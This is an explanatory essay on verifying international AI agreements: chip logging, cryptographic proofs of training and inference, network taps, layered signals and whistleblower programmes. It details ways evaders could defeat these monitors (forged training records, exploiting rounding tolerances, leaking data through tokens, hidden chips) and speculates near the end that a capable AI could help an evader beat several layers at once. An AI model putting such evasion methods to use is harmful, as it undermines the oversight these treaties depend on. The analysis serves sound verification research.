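A treaty body should also avoid secret methods because its equipment has to go inside the buildings of the government it is watching. That government will want to examine the equipment for the same reason that rivals would want a monitoring chip to have an open design. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the inspected side must be able to check what the monitor collects, keeps and passes on. Even a harmless-looking record of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers for a war.

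One of two precedents from nuclear arms control is the sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty lists the locations of its 337 planned stations and laboratories, which monitor for radioactive material and for shock waves in the ground, sea and air. Every member state can see the data. A government planning a secret test therefore knows where all the sensors are, but it can't stop an explosion from shaking the ground. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea made no known attempt to muffle them.

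A government that wanted to hide a nuclear test could weaken the shock by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Daley says this method is real, but that its usefulness depends on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction work and the other evidence it would leave. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheating government. Publishing the network's design allowed both sides to argue about the same sensors, though it couldn't settle the argument.

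The other precedent is equipment for checking nuclear warheads before a country dismantles them. Inspectors want to know that an object is a real warhead, but its owner can't let them see the design. One solution is a device that measures the object's radiation inside a sealed case and shows only a green or a red light. The owner must be sure that the device doesn't secretly record the measurements, and the inspectors must be sure that the owner can't make the green light come on for a fake. Both sides therefore need to examine the device, so neither can keep the device's design secret from the other. British and Norwegian scientists began working together on such equipment in 2007, but no treaty has yet used it to confirm that an object is a warhead.

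Random choice is useful here too, because it lets each side examine equipment without having to trust the unit it can't take apart. Suppose a monitor brings ten identical power meters to a data centre. The operator picks one at random to install and two others to dissect. If all ten contained a hidden transmitter that dissection could reveal, the operator would find it. A monitor that wanted to spy would do best to tamper with three of the ten. It would then have about an 18% chance of getting a rigged meter installed without discovery, and the operator would have a 53% chance of finding one during dissection. The monitor also needs to seal the installed meter and check it later, because the operator might tamper with it.

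Under a treaty of this kind, the monitor can still keep its signing keys and its next random choices secret. Governments will also go on using their own satellites and spies, whose methods they don't have to explain. Daley points out that no agreement about equipment can limit what an intelligence agency works out from other sources.

An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test-ban network. Daley thinks AI monitoring needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin before governments agree on a treaty. When a test's details would help evaders, Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides keep the methods secret but publish the conclusions and the range of uncertainty. For example, such a panel could hide 100 trackers in servers, ask experienced searchers to find them, and publish only the share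 they missed.

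## What can cryptographic proofs of computation guarantee?

A government won't hand its AI models and training data to a rival's inspectors, but it could prove some facts about them without revealing the models or data. The methods are public and come mostly from cryptography. They can provide much stronger evidence than a power meter or a satellite image, but on narrower questions.

### Sealing a record

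A cryptographic commitment fixes data at a certain time without revealing it. Suppose a developer must decide in advance how many steps a training run will take, but wants to keep the number private for now. It writes "40,000 steps", adds a long random number, and puts both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The monitor receives only the fingerprint. A month later, the developer reveals the text and the random number, and the monitor computes the fingerprint itself. If the developer had changed 40,000 to 50,000, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

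Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint under a good hash function, so the developer can't later claim a different number of steps. The random number prevents the monitor from discovering the number of steps by computing the fingerprint of every plausible number and seeing which one matches.

One fingerprint can also cover a whole dataset. The developer hashes each item, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. To show later that a dataset of a billion items included a particular one, the developer reveals that item and about 30 of the fingerprints, which together take up less than a kilobyte.

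A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed, but the record may have been false from the start. The monitor still needs a way to check the record against what the chips did.

### Fingerprints of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this for large training runs:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip, copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage, and logs a fingerprint of the copy.
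2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including its data, its settings and the full weights at regular intervals.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads the fingerprints they logged, and asks for the record of the run behind each one.
4. On a small computer cluster that both sides trust, the inspector reruns a few segments of the training, each from one saved set of weights to the next, and compares the results with the record.
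5. If the record holds up, the inspector checks it against the rules, such as a limit on total computing.

In Shavit's example, each chip logs a fingerprint of its weights once every ten days on average, so a month's training on 10,000 chips would leave about 30,000 fingerprints to explain. Shavit estimates that if there were 10 million chips to watch, about 230 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

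Nearly all of this monitoring method can be public, including the hash function, the firmware and the procedure for rerunning segments. But the developer must not be able to predict when a chip will log its weights, because the developer could then swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The developer also must not know which chips and segments the inspector will choose. The chips' signing keys must stay secret for as long as the system is in use.

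Shavit would also let monitors keep some of their tests for false records secret. This is a better use of secrecy than hiding how a power detector works, because the developer has to commit to its record before it sees the tests. If the monitor invents a better test two years later, it can run that test on the old record, which the developer can no longer change to pass.

The scheme fails if a developer can invent a false training history that leads to the logged weights. Researchers have already produced fakes that fooled an early version of the rerunning test. That version was designed to settle disputes over who owned a model, in which the forger was assumed not to know how the owner had trained it. A developer breaking a treaty knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on the fake than on the training.

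A monitor can make training records harder to forge by requiring every run to start from weights that a public formula generates from a short seed. A developer then can't pass off logged weights as the random starting point of a new run, or report one long run as several short ones. The monitor can also require developers to commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they don't yet know which weights the chips will log. This second rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way. Shavit knew of no efficient version of the test that was provably secure, and Baker and colleagues still listed detecting such forgeries as an open problem in 2025.

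### Moving the evidence outside the chip

Many chips already in use lack the security hardware that Shavit's logging needs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes putting the logging equipment on the network cables instead.

The monitor's taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers, compute fingerprints of it, and send only the fingerprints out of the building. A splitter gives the operator a copy of what the taps send. The operator recomputes the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the taps aren't leaking anything else.

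Later, the monitor picks some fingerprints at random. The operator feeds the matching traffic into a small, isolated computer room in its own building, where at least three computers repeat the work that supposedly produced it. The operator trusts one of these computers, the monitor trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. If the computers agree, they release a very short verdict. If they don't, nothing leaves the room, and the operator and monitor investigate.

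Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The only parts both must trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which an inspector can check with a microscope. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses similar redundancy for customers who rent computing. A customer gives the same job to several providers and gets the right answer if at least one of them is honest.

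Cankaya wants operators to be able to install the equipment in existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. These targets are untested because the complete system has been designed but not built.

The design also assumes that guards can control the building. Anyone who ran an extra cable around a tap would defeat the design without breaking the cryptography. Cankaya therefore wants constant monitoring of the perimeter, the people who enter and the devices they handle, plus sensors for radio or sound signals that could carry data out. The aim is to keep hidden channels below about a thousand bits a second, because closing them completely would be much harder.

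An operator who reads the design can build a copy and practise attacking it in private, which was the most dangerous situation in the telemetry tests. Cankaya accepts this, but argues that a real attack would have to beat every layer at once, every time, and that an operator who wants to cheat unnoticed can't fail even once. This argument is reasonable if the layers are independent, but much weaker if one corrupt guard could disable several of them.

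Taps also work better for inference than for training. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, and mostly text and files pass in and out. Chips training a model together exchange corrections across the whole cluster, so the monitor must either treat the cluster as one group or tap its much faster internal links.

Checking a sample of the traffic doesn't show that the servers did nothing else. An operator might run a hidden job and leave the results in memory until it found a way to get them out. To prevent this, the monitor could fill a machine's entire memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a short time. If the hidden results were still in memory, there wouldn't be room for all the random data.

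samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post for the engineering company Amodo Design, describes early tests of this idea on Nvidia H200 chips. Wiping a system with the newer GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, because disks are slow to write, but a single tray of those chips would take about 43 minutes without the disks. If the monitor required a wipe every week, the machines would be out of use 14% of the time in the first case and 0.4% in the second. Operators would therefore have good reason to keep disks out of the monitored servers.

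### When honest runs don't match

Rerunning work is a fair test only if work done honestly gives the same result each time, and on AI chips it often doesn't. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a chip kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000, because each sum would round back to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on which circuits finish first. The resulting differences grow over many training steps.

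Shavit deals with this by allowing a tolerance. The inspector accepts a segment if

‖*W* − *W*′‖ < *ε*

where *W* is the set of weights in the developer's record, *W*′ is the set that the inspector gets, and *ε* is the largest distance between them that rounding should cause.

A tolerance wide enough to allow for honest developers' rounding errors also lets dishonest developers change the weights by the same amount. The inspector starts each segment from the developer's own saved weights, so the check on one segment doesn't detect deviations carried over from earlier ones. In a run of 1,000 segments, even if every rounding error were as large as the tolerance, *ε*, the errors would point in different directions and typically add up to about 32*ε*. A developer who pushed the weights in the same direction every time could move them by up to 1,000*ε*. These figures ignore the way training itself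 enlarges or corrects such shifts. Nobody has shown how much forbidden training a developer could hide this way.

If a check of inference is inexact, the operator can smuggle data out in the tokens. Suppose that for one token in 100, two choices would both pass the check. The operator can then send one hidden bit with each of those tokens. A service that produces a billion tokens a day could leak 1.25 megabytes a day. At that rate it would take more than 2,000 years to send the weights of a one-terabyte model, but only a day to send the text of a long report.

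It would be better if rerunning a computation gave exactly the same result. Cankaya argues that operators can achieve this for inference if they avoid calculations whose order depends on timing, and record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips, and the size of each batch of requests. Of these, only the batch size changes while a model is in service. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model in software, so the monitor wouldn't need the same chips as the operator.

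Exact repetition costs more in training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that exact repetition added 1.6–8.2% to the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. But for one common way of splitting a large model across chips, the available settings for exact results cut the speed of communication between chips by 64–89%. They propose writing new software to avoid this slowdown.

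Exact repetition also makes every mismatch a possible violation, even when a faulty chip or a cosmic ray caused it. The agreement won't last long if the monitor treats each fault as cheating, but if it always accepts "hardware fault" as an explanation, cheats will use it too. Cankaya thinks both sides should first measure the normal fault rate and agree on how to investigate anything unusual.

### Proofs that need no rerun

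A zero-knowledge proof can convince a monitor that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data it uses. The monitor doesn't have to repeat the calculation or bring its own computer into the building. The developer turns the calculation into a set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The monitor then sends random challenges that false values would almost certainly fail.

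Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it, as with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in AI. Multiplying two tables *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and columns, takes a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed answer *C*, the monitor can pick a random column of 10,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. This takes only 300 million multiplications, and a wrong *C* will almost never pass. In a zero-knowledge proof, the monitor makes a comparable test without seeing the tables.

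The test needs exact arithmetic, so most systems first convert the model to whole numbers and then prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore limits its guarantee to training that followed the rules "under quantization/approximation tolerances". Such proofs also generally reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

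Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare recent systems, including one by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, that tests only the finished model. These are the times on a single A100 chip:

| What the developer proves | Model size | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of a model over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes |
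| One step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model | 3–13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes |
| A finished model's score on a 512-token text | 13 billion parameters | 2 minutes, for the operations covered |

The fine-tuning proof takes four minutes per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps would keep one chip busy for four weeks, while running them would take about 40 minutes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a full training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

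Liang and colleagues avoid most of this work by proving how well the finished model does on texts that the auditor chooses. Because the proof covers only the finished model, the work doesn't grow with the length of training, but the proof also can't be used to enforce a limit on training. The developer could also submit a weak model and keep a stronger one secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a sample of the training computation, which would still tie the proof to the training run. The developer commits to its method, data and starting weights, then publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step. Taps on the network between servers provide independent evidence that the work took place. The auditor picks steps and individual numbers at random, and the developer proves that those numbers follow from the committed method. The proof covers the chips' actual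 arithmetic, including the rounding, and keeps the model's design private.

They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the developer's costs and could be ready for a first deployment in about 36 months, around mid-2029. But sampling makes the guarantee partly statistical. With 4,605 randomly chosen numbers, the chance of missing a change is about 1 in 10²⁰ if it affects 1% of a table, but 63% if it affects only 0.01%.

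The plan is also far from finished. It lists 13 unsolved problems, and the riskiest is proving the backward pass of training for a model with at least a million parameters. According to the plan, nobody has done this. That presumably means in the chips' own arithmetic, because the plan also describes whole-number proofs of fine-tuning for much larger models. If it is impossible, the system would need a redesign. The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token. All three matter a great deal for today's most advanced models.

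Sampled proofs of inference are closer to practical use. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof passed, the monitor could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's declared requests broke the rules.

### Chips the monitor doesn't know about

If everything works, these methods show that the declared chips did the declared work, within any tolerance and sampling error, but they can't show that no other chips exist. An operator with 100,000 declared chips and 10,000 hidden ones could give perfect proofs for all the work on the declared chips while training a forbidden model on the hidden ones.

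A zero-knowledge proof by itself shows that the answer to a calculation is right, but not when or on which chips the calculation ran. Evidence of that has to come from taps or from keys inside the chips. Shavit would also exempt a share of known chips from monitoring for work such as climate modelling, because there was no simple way to tell that work from AI training.

Designers of these systems can reasonably reply that hidden chips are a problem for chip tracking and politics to solve, not for methods of checking computation. Proofs about declared chips are valuable even if other chips are hidden, because they stop an operator from training a forbidden model in the data centres it already has. To train one on 10,000 chips, the operator would have to buy and hide another 10,000, which would cost about $500 million at $50,000 each. Without the proofs, it could use its declared chips and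 pay only to disguise the training.

But the reply doesn't extend the guarantee to undeclared chips, and better proofs give cheats more reason to use them. Even governments that cooperated fully would struggle to count the world's chips accurately enough, and Shavit points out that hundreds of thousands were already in use before anyone kept track. Shavit's scheme therefore includes a directory of chip owners. A treaty that funded proofs but not chip tracking would mostly provide reassurance about the operators least likely to cheat.

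### Keys, mistakes and new mathematics

Publishing a cryptographic method shouldn't weaken it, but the method can still fail in other ways. Keys can leak, as they can in location checks, and programmers can make mistakes. If they leave one equation out of a zero-knowledge system, it may accept false proofs without anyone noticing. Outsiders can find such mistakes if the system is public, but sabotage in a chip factory is harder to spot. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

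The mathematics can also fail. In late 2026, US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This matters for monitoring because a government that finds such a weakness may keep it secret, and could then forge signatures that everyone else still considered safe.

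Unlike a website, a monitoring chip may not be able to change its encryption through a software update. The small security blocks that Petrie proposed would check licences with elliptic-curve signatures, according to Ansari, and a large enough quantum computer could break these. Anyone with such a computer could then forge licences for every chip with these blocks, and the authority would have to replace the chips because the blocks' public keys are permanent. Such a design might take up to eight years to develop and spread, so one started in 2027 might not become common until 2035.

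Designers should therefore make the algorithm replaceable as well as the key. The chip checks a signature to confirm that an update is genuine, so if that signature relies on the broken algorithm, an attacker can install its own update. Designers could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. The small blocks use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, and a second algorithm of the same size would raise that to about 1%, though the newer algorithms may need more. The chip must also block a return to old firmware, or its owner could undo the repair.

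Proof systems are easier to change because they are software. Most proof systems for large models use commitments based on elliptic curves, but Xia and colleagues note that designers can usually choose the commitment separately from the rest of the proof. Designers could switch to commitments based on hash functions, which will probably resist quantum computers, though the proofs would tend to be larger.

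Old records also need protection, because a monitor that receives an operator's encrypted training data today could keep a copy and decrypt it in ten years. Cankaya's design avoids this risk by never letting confidential data leave the building, even in encrypted form. Its taps are also separate boxes on a cable, so if their hash function became unsafe, engineers could replace the boxes without touching the AI chips.

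## Can several signals make up for each other's failures?

Proofs of computation cover only the chips a monitor knows about, and a search for buildings can miss small ones. Most plans for verifying AI treaties therefore combine several methods, in the hope that one will catch an operator who evades another.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but few holes go all the way through the stack. The paper describes ten methods, gives a way to evade each, and suggests other methods to cover the gaps. For example, customs records won't show chips that a country makes for itself, but inspectors at its chip factories could compare what the factories can produce with what the government has declared.

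Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach the same conclusion from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume, among other things, that training spread over many sites will work almost as well as training at one, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. They think a monitor could run two technical schemes, one using the confidential-computing features of existing chips and the other using separate devices to record network traffic. A flaw in the chips' security would not affect the network devices. But both schemes would send data to a jointly secured data centre for checking, so a flaw there could undermine both.

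### Six layers and what they share

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which they call "largely independent". They use "layer" to mean a set of similar methods that could verify a whole agreement on its own. To do so, a layer has to establish that operators describe their declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that declared chips do nothing else, and that nobody has many undeclared chips.

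The first layer is security built into AI chips. Secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, could make the chip sign a record of everything it does. This record gives the clearest view of the chip's work, but only on chips that have the feature. The monitor needs other ways to find older clusters and the factories making new chips.

Network taps, the second layer, don't depend on accurate reports from the AI chip, but they are useless if the operator encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. Tapping every link between chips would also require redesigning hardware that manufacturers often package with the chips. Simpler taps capture less, so the monitor would also have to rerun some of the declared work.

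The third layer, power meters and other sensors, can indicate how hard the chips worked but not what they produced, so it also depends on rerunning work. The second and third layers may therefore both need small computer clusters that the two sides trust.

The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology, and they help protect the technical layers, because defeating those layers takes skilled people, who might reveal the attempt. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A monitor might be able to give most of the leading ones a way to report attempts to break the chips' security.

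"Largely independent" is accurate for some of these layers but overstates the independence of others. A flaw in chip firmware doesn't affect an engineer's willingness to report a violation. But whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on someone who knows about the violation revealing it, so a government that uses 30 loyal people and watches them closely weakens all three.

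### What independence is worth

Suppose three signals each miss 30% of violations. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same violation only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that a single cause defeats all three in 20% of cases, and that they fail independently in the other 80%. The share they jointly miss is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.222, or about 22%.

Adding a fourth signal with the same weakness would lower the chance that all the signals fail only to 20.6%, and adding more could not bring it below 20%. With three signals, it would fall to 12% if the common cause applied in 10% of cases instead of 20%. A monitor with three decent signals should usually find out what they have in common before adding another.

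More signals also mean more false alarms. If each of three signals independently flags 1% of innocent sites, and any one of them can trigger an inquiry, about 3% of innocent sites will face one. The monitor can reduce this by waiting for signals to agree, but it will then miss more violations.

| Signals needed to start an inquiry | Innocent sites flagged, out of 10,000 | Violations missed if failures are independent | Violations missed with the common cause |
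|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 297 | 2.7% | 22% |
| At least two | 3 | 22% | 37% |
| All three | Almost none | 66% | 73% |

A reasonable compromise is to respond to one alarm with a step that takes little effort and inspect only sites that set off two. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation, which starts with a request for clarification and moves to a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the chips.

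The low false-alarm figures in the table also assume that the signals err independently. A legitimate bitcoin mine gives off heat, draws a steady load and has large fans outside. If those are the three signals, the mine will set off all of them, and three alarms will be hardly better evidence than one.

### Three jobs, and the easiest one to beat

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitor's work into three jobs. The first is to prevent uncontrolled acquisition by making sure that new chips go to monitored sites. The second is to detect hidden capacity, meaning existing chips at sites the monitor doesn't know about. The third is to prevent escape from control by stopping operators from using monitored chips for forbidden work.

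An evader needs only one way past the monitor. Suppose a monitor would catch 99% of forbidden runs on declared chips but only 40% of those on hidden chips. A sensible evader would use hidden chips, so the effective detection rate is 40%, and another check on declared chips would not raise it. Baker and colleagues apply the same rule to their own four goals.

The eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared are strongest where chips are already under control. Together they contain 15 kinds of measure against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and 8 for detecting hidden capacity. Two proposals have no measures for detecting hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first as violations require less computing, but they don't conclude that most research should go to detection, because progress may be easier on preventing escape and uncontrolled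 acquisition.

Good tracking of new chips would also make it easier to search for hidden chips. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the only chips left to find would be those made before the agreement began. Because one signal can reduce what another has to find, some pairs of signals are much more useful than others.

| Pair of signals | Jobs covered | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
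| Satellite images and electricity records | Detecting hidden capacity | Small sites |
| Power meter and rerun training records | Preventing escape | Undeclared chips |
| Satellite images and factory counts | Detecting hidden capacity and preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Small sites with chips made before counting began |
| Factory counts and rerun training records | Preventing uncontrolled acquisition and escape | Old chips that nobody declared |

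Satellite images and factory counts complement each other well, because splitting a data centre into smaller ones makes it harder to spot from above but doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. In a declared data centre, power metering and reruns of recorded training are still worth combining. Equipment that smooths the power draw can hide the rhythm of training from the meter, but it doesn't help a false training record pass a rerun.

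### Small sites and colluding governments

Small sites weaken several signals at once. They are harder to find in satellite images and electricity records. They also employ fewer people and attract less public attention, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect human sources to become scarcer too. Because chips and training methods keep improving, Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could forever prevent violations that use a fixed amount of computing. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences.

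A government that colludes with its companies could corrupt several signals without making any site smaller. In ordinary computer security, users can usually trust someone, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty monitor may find all of these parties working against it on a government's orders. The same government could have the state electricity company falsify load records and the customs office falsify import figures. The monitor would seem to have several separate sources, but a single government decision could falsify them all.

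Evidence from outside the country is the best protection because the government can't easily change a foreign manufacturer's sales records, the exporting country's customs figures or a satellite image taken last year. It can still hide what happens to the chips after they arrive, so the monitor also needs some access or sources inside the country.

### How far has distributed training come?

Spreading a training run over many sites would let an evader keep every site small. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company linking its own data centres and a community training a model over the internet without central control.

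A company could split a training run across many sites without trying to hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart to get enough electricity. Each site would draw more than 800 megawatts on average, about 80 times the size at which satellites find data centres fairly reliably. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

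Internet training has produced much smaller models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a public run in 2025 that trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters. The participants used pipeline parallelism, in which each computer holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Slow connections hold this method back less as models grow, because doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data that has to travel. Researchers are still working on the connection problem. *ResBM* (2026) concerns pipelines with little bandwidth, and *Agora* (2026) concerns internet training that anyone can join.

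By a common rule of thumb, a 7.5-billion-parameter model needs about 150 billion tokens of training text. Training it would take roughly 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1,500 times less than the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (Epoch AI, 2025), Jaime Sevilla estimated that decentralised training was growing about 20-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,500-fold increase would take about two and a half years. Sevilla thought decentralised training of frontier models was technically feasible, but that decentralised developers were unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade.

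That is less reassuring about governments, because volunteers have to persuade thousands of people to lend them chips, while a government may already own the chips and only need to spread them out. Splitting a run still costs money, about a third of the bill in the earlier example with five cloud providers, but a determined government could afford it.

Distributed training weakens some signals much more than others. Baker and colleagues expect it to make inspections of suspicious buildings less useful, but think chip tracking and whistleblower programmes could still work. But a run on thousands of consumer devices would make most technical methods fail at once, because they monitor specialised AI chips.

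### Making the records agree

A monitor can learn more from its signals by checking whether they agree. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips that answer requests from customers, and secretly installs another 2,000 in the same building to train a model. The building now draws about 12 megawatts instead of 10. The operator could hide the difference by switching off 2,000 of the declared chips, but it would then answer fewer requests, and its network traffic would fall. It could invent requests to restore the traffic, but they would bring in no revenue.

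The operator also has to explain how it got the chips. At $50,000 each, they cost $100 million, and a supplier has a record of the sale. Technicians have to install and repair them. Every false record requires others, many of them in files that other companies keep.

Wasil and colleagues mention a similar check on national statistics, in which economists compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were too high. Baker and colleagues would also check whether a declared activity makes sense for the company. For example, an AI developer that said it had spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations would need to explain why.

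Publishing the list of comparisons weakens them little, because an operator who knows that the monitor will compare its electricity bill with its sales still has to make the two match. But the check depends on how independent the record keepers are from each other. A government that controls the power company, the operator and the supplier can make all their records agree, so at least one record should come from someone the evader can't control. For example, the gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs figures was discovered because two governments had recorded the same trade.

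Small errors leave some room for cheating even when every record is honest. Suppose a monitor can't distinguish misuse of 5% of an operator's computing from ordinary variation. An operator with 100,000 declared chips could divert the work of 5,000 without standing out. If it could also hide 5,000 undeclared chips, it would have the equivalent of 10,000 for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each check at, for example, half the limit for the whole agreement. Averaging three independent estimates, each with a typical error of 5%, would also help by reducing the typical error to about 3%.

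### Public methods, secret sources

A whistleblower programme can make all its methods public as long as it keeps secret who has used it. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the monitor, for visits of equal length. The employer would know who went, but not who reported anything.

Employees may not know about a violation because their employer has told each of them only a little. The monitor could let them read the parts of the employer's declaration that concern their own work, on an isolated computer whose screen neither side's guards can see. An engineer who had worked on a run with 8,000 chips might notice that the declaration listed 3,000, and could report the discrepancy without the monitor seeing the employer's code.

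An exposed human source could go to prison or worse, and a monitor can't replace that person as it would a leaked key. Scher and Thiergart therefore want sources to have guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

Large projects give a monitor many potential sources. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each person on a forbidden project of that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. The real chances could be lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and warn them that informers are punished.

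Rewards can encourage people to report violations. Wasil and colleagues describe three whistleblowers who received $83 million between them for helping American regulators win a $415 million settlement from the bank Merrill Lynch. Rewards may also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report. An inspection could supply that evidence.

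Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody wants to report it. An inspector might separately ask two engineers how long a run took and compare their answers with the declaration. The permitted topics can be agreed in public, while the inspector chooses the exact questions on the day. Accomplices can rehearse a story, but their answers also have to match on details they didn't expect to be asked about.

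Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in less than a year. Harack and colleagues also value that speed, but consider these methods too unreliable to be the only basis for an agreement. Their caution is sensible, since nobody knows how many people would speak up under a government determined to silence them. Whistleblowing and interviews are most valuable in the years before the technical layers are ready, and afterwards as protection against attempts to sabotage those layers.

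### An evader with very capable AI

AI may reduce the number of people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues note that AI systems are taking over more programming and research, so a forbidden project may need fewer engineers. They expect some people to remain, including managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres. But if a project shrank from 287 people to 30, the chance of a report in the example above would fall from 94% to 26%.

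A more serious worry is that a very capable AI system could help an evader against several layers at once. It might look for flaws in a chip's firmware, design a training schedule that a power detector would miss, and write thousands of false records that agree with each other. An evader today needs different specialists for these tasks, which is one reason to expect the layers to fail separately. If one system could do all of them, it would become a common cause of failure like the one that raised the joint miss rate from 2.7% to 22%. This is speculation, and nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk, but it is a good reason not to assume that the product of today's miss rates will hold for the next ten years.

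Monitors could also use AI. Baker and colleagues suggest AI auditors that examine an operator's confidential data, report a short verdict, and then have their memory wiped, which is impossible with human inspectors. A treaty could also require developers to train AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation. However, a government already breaking the agreement may have a better model than the monitor.

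Signals that depend on physical effects or on records kept abroad should remain the most reliable. Better software may let an evader do more with each chip, but the chips will still give off heat. An AI system can forge the buyer's copy of an invoice in seconds, but it would have to break into a foreign company's computers to change the seller's copy, and it could not change how many chips were delivered several years earlier.
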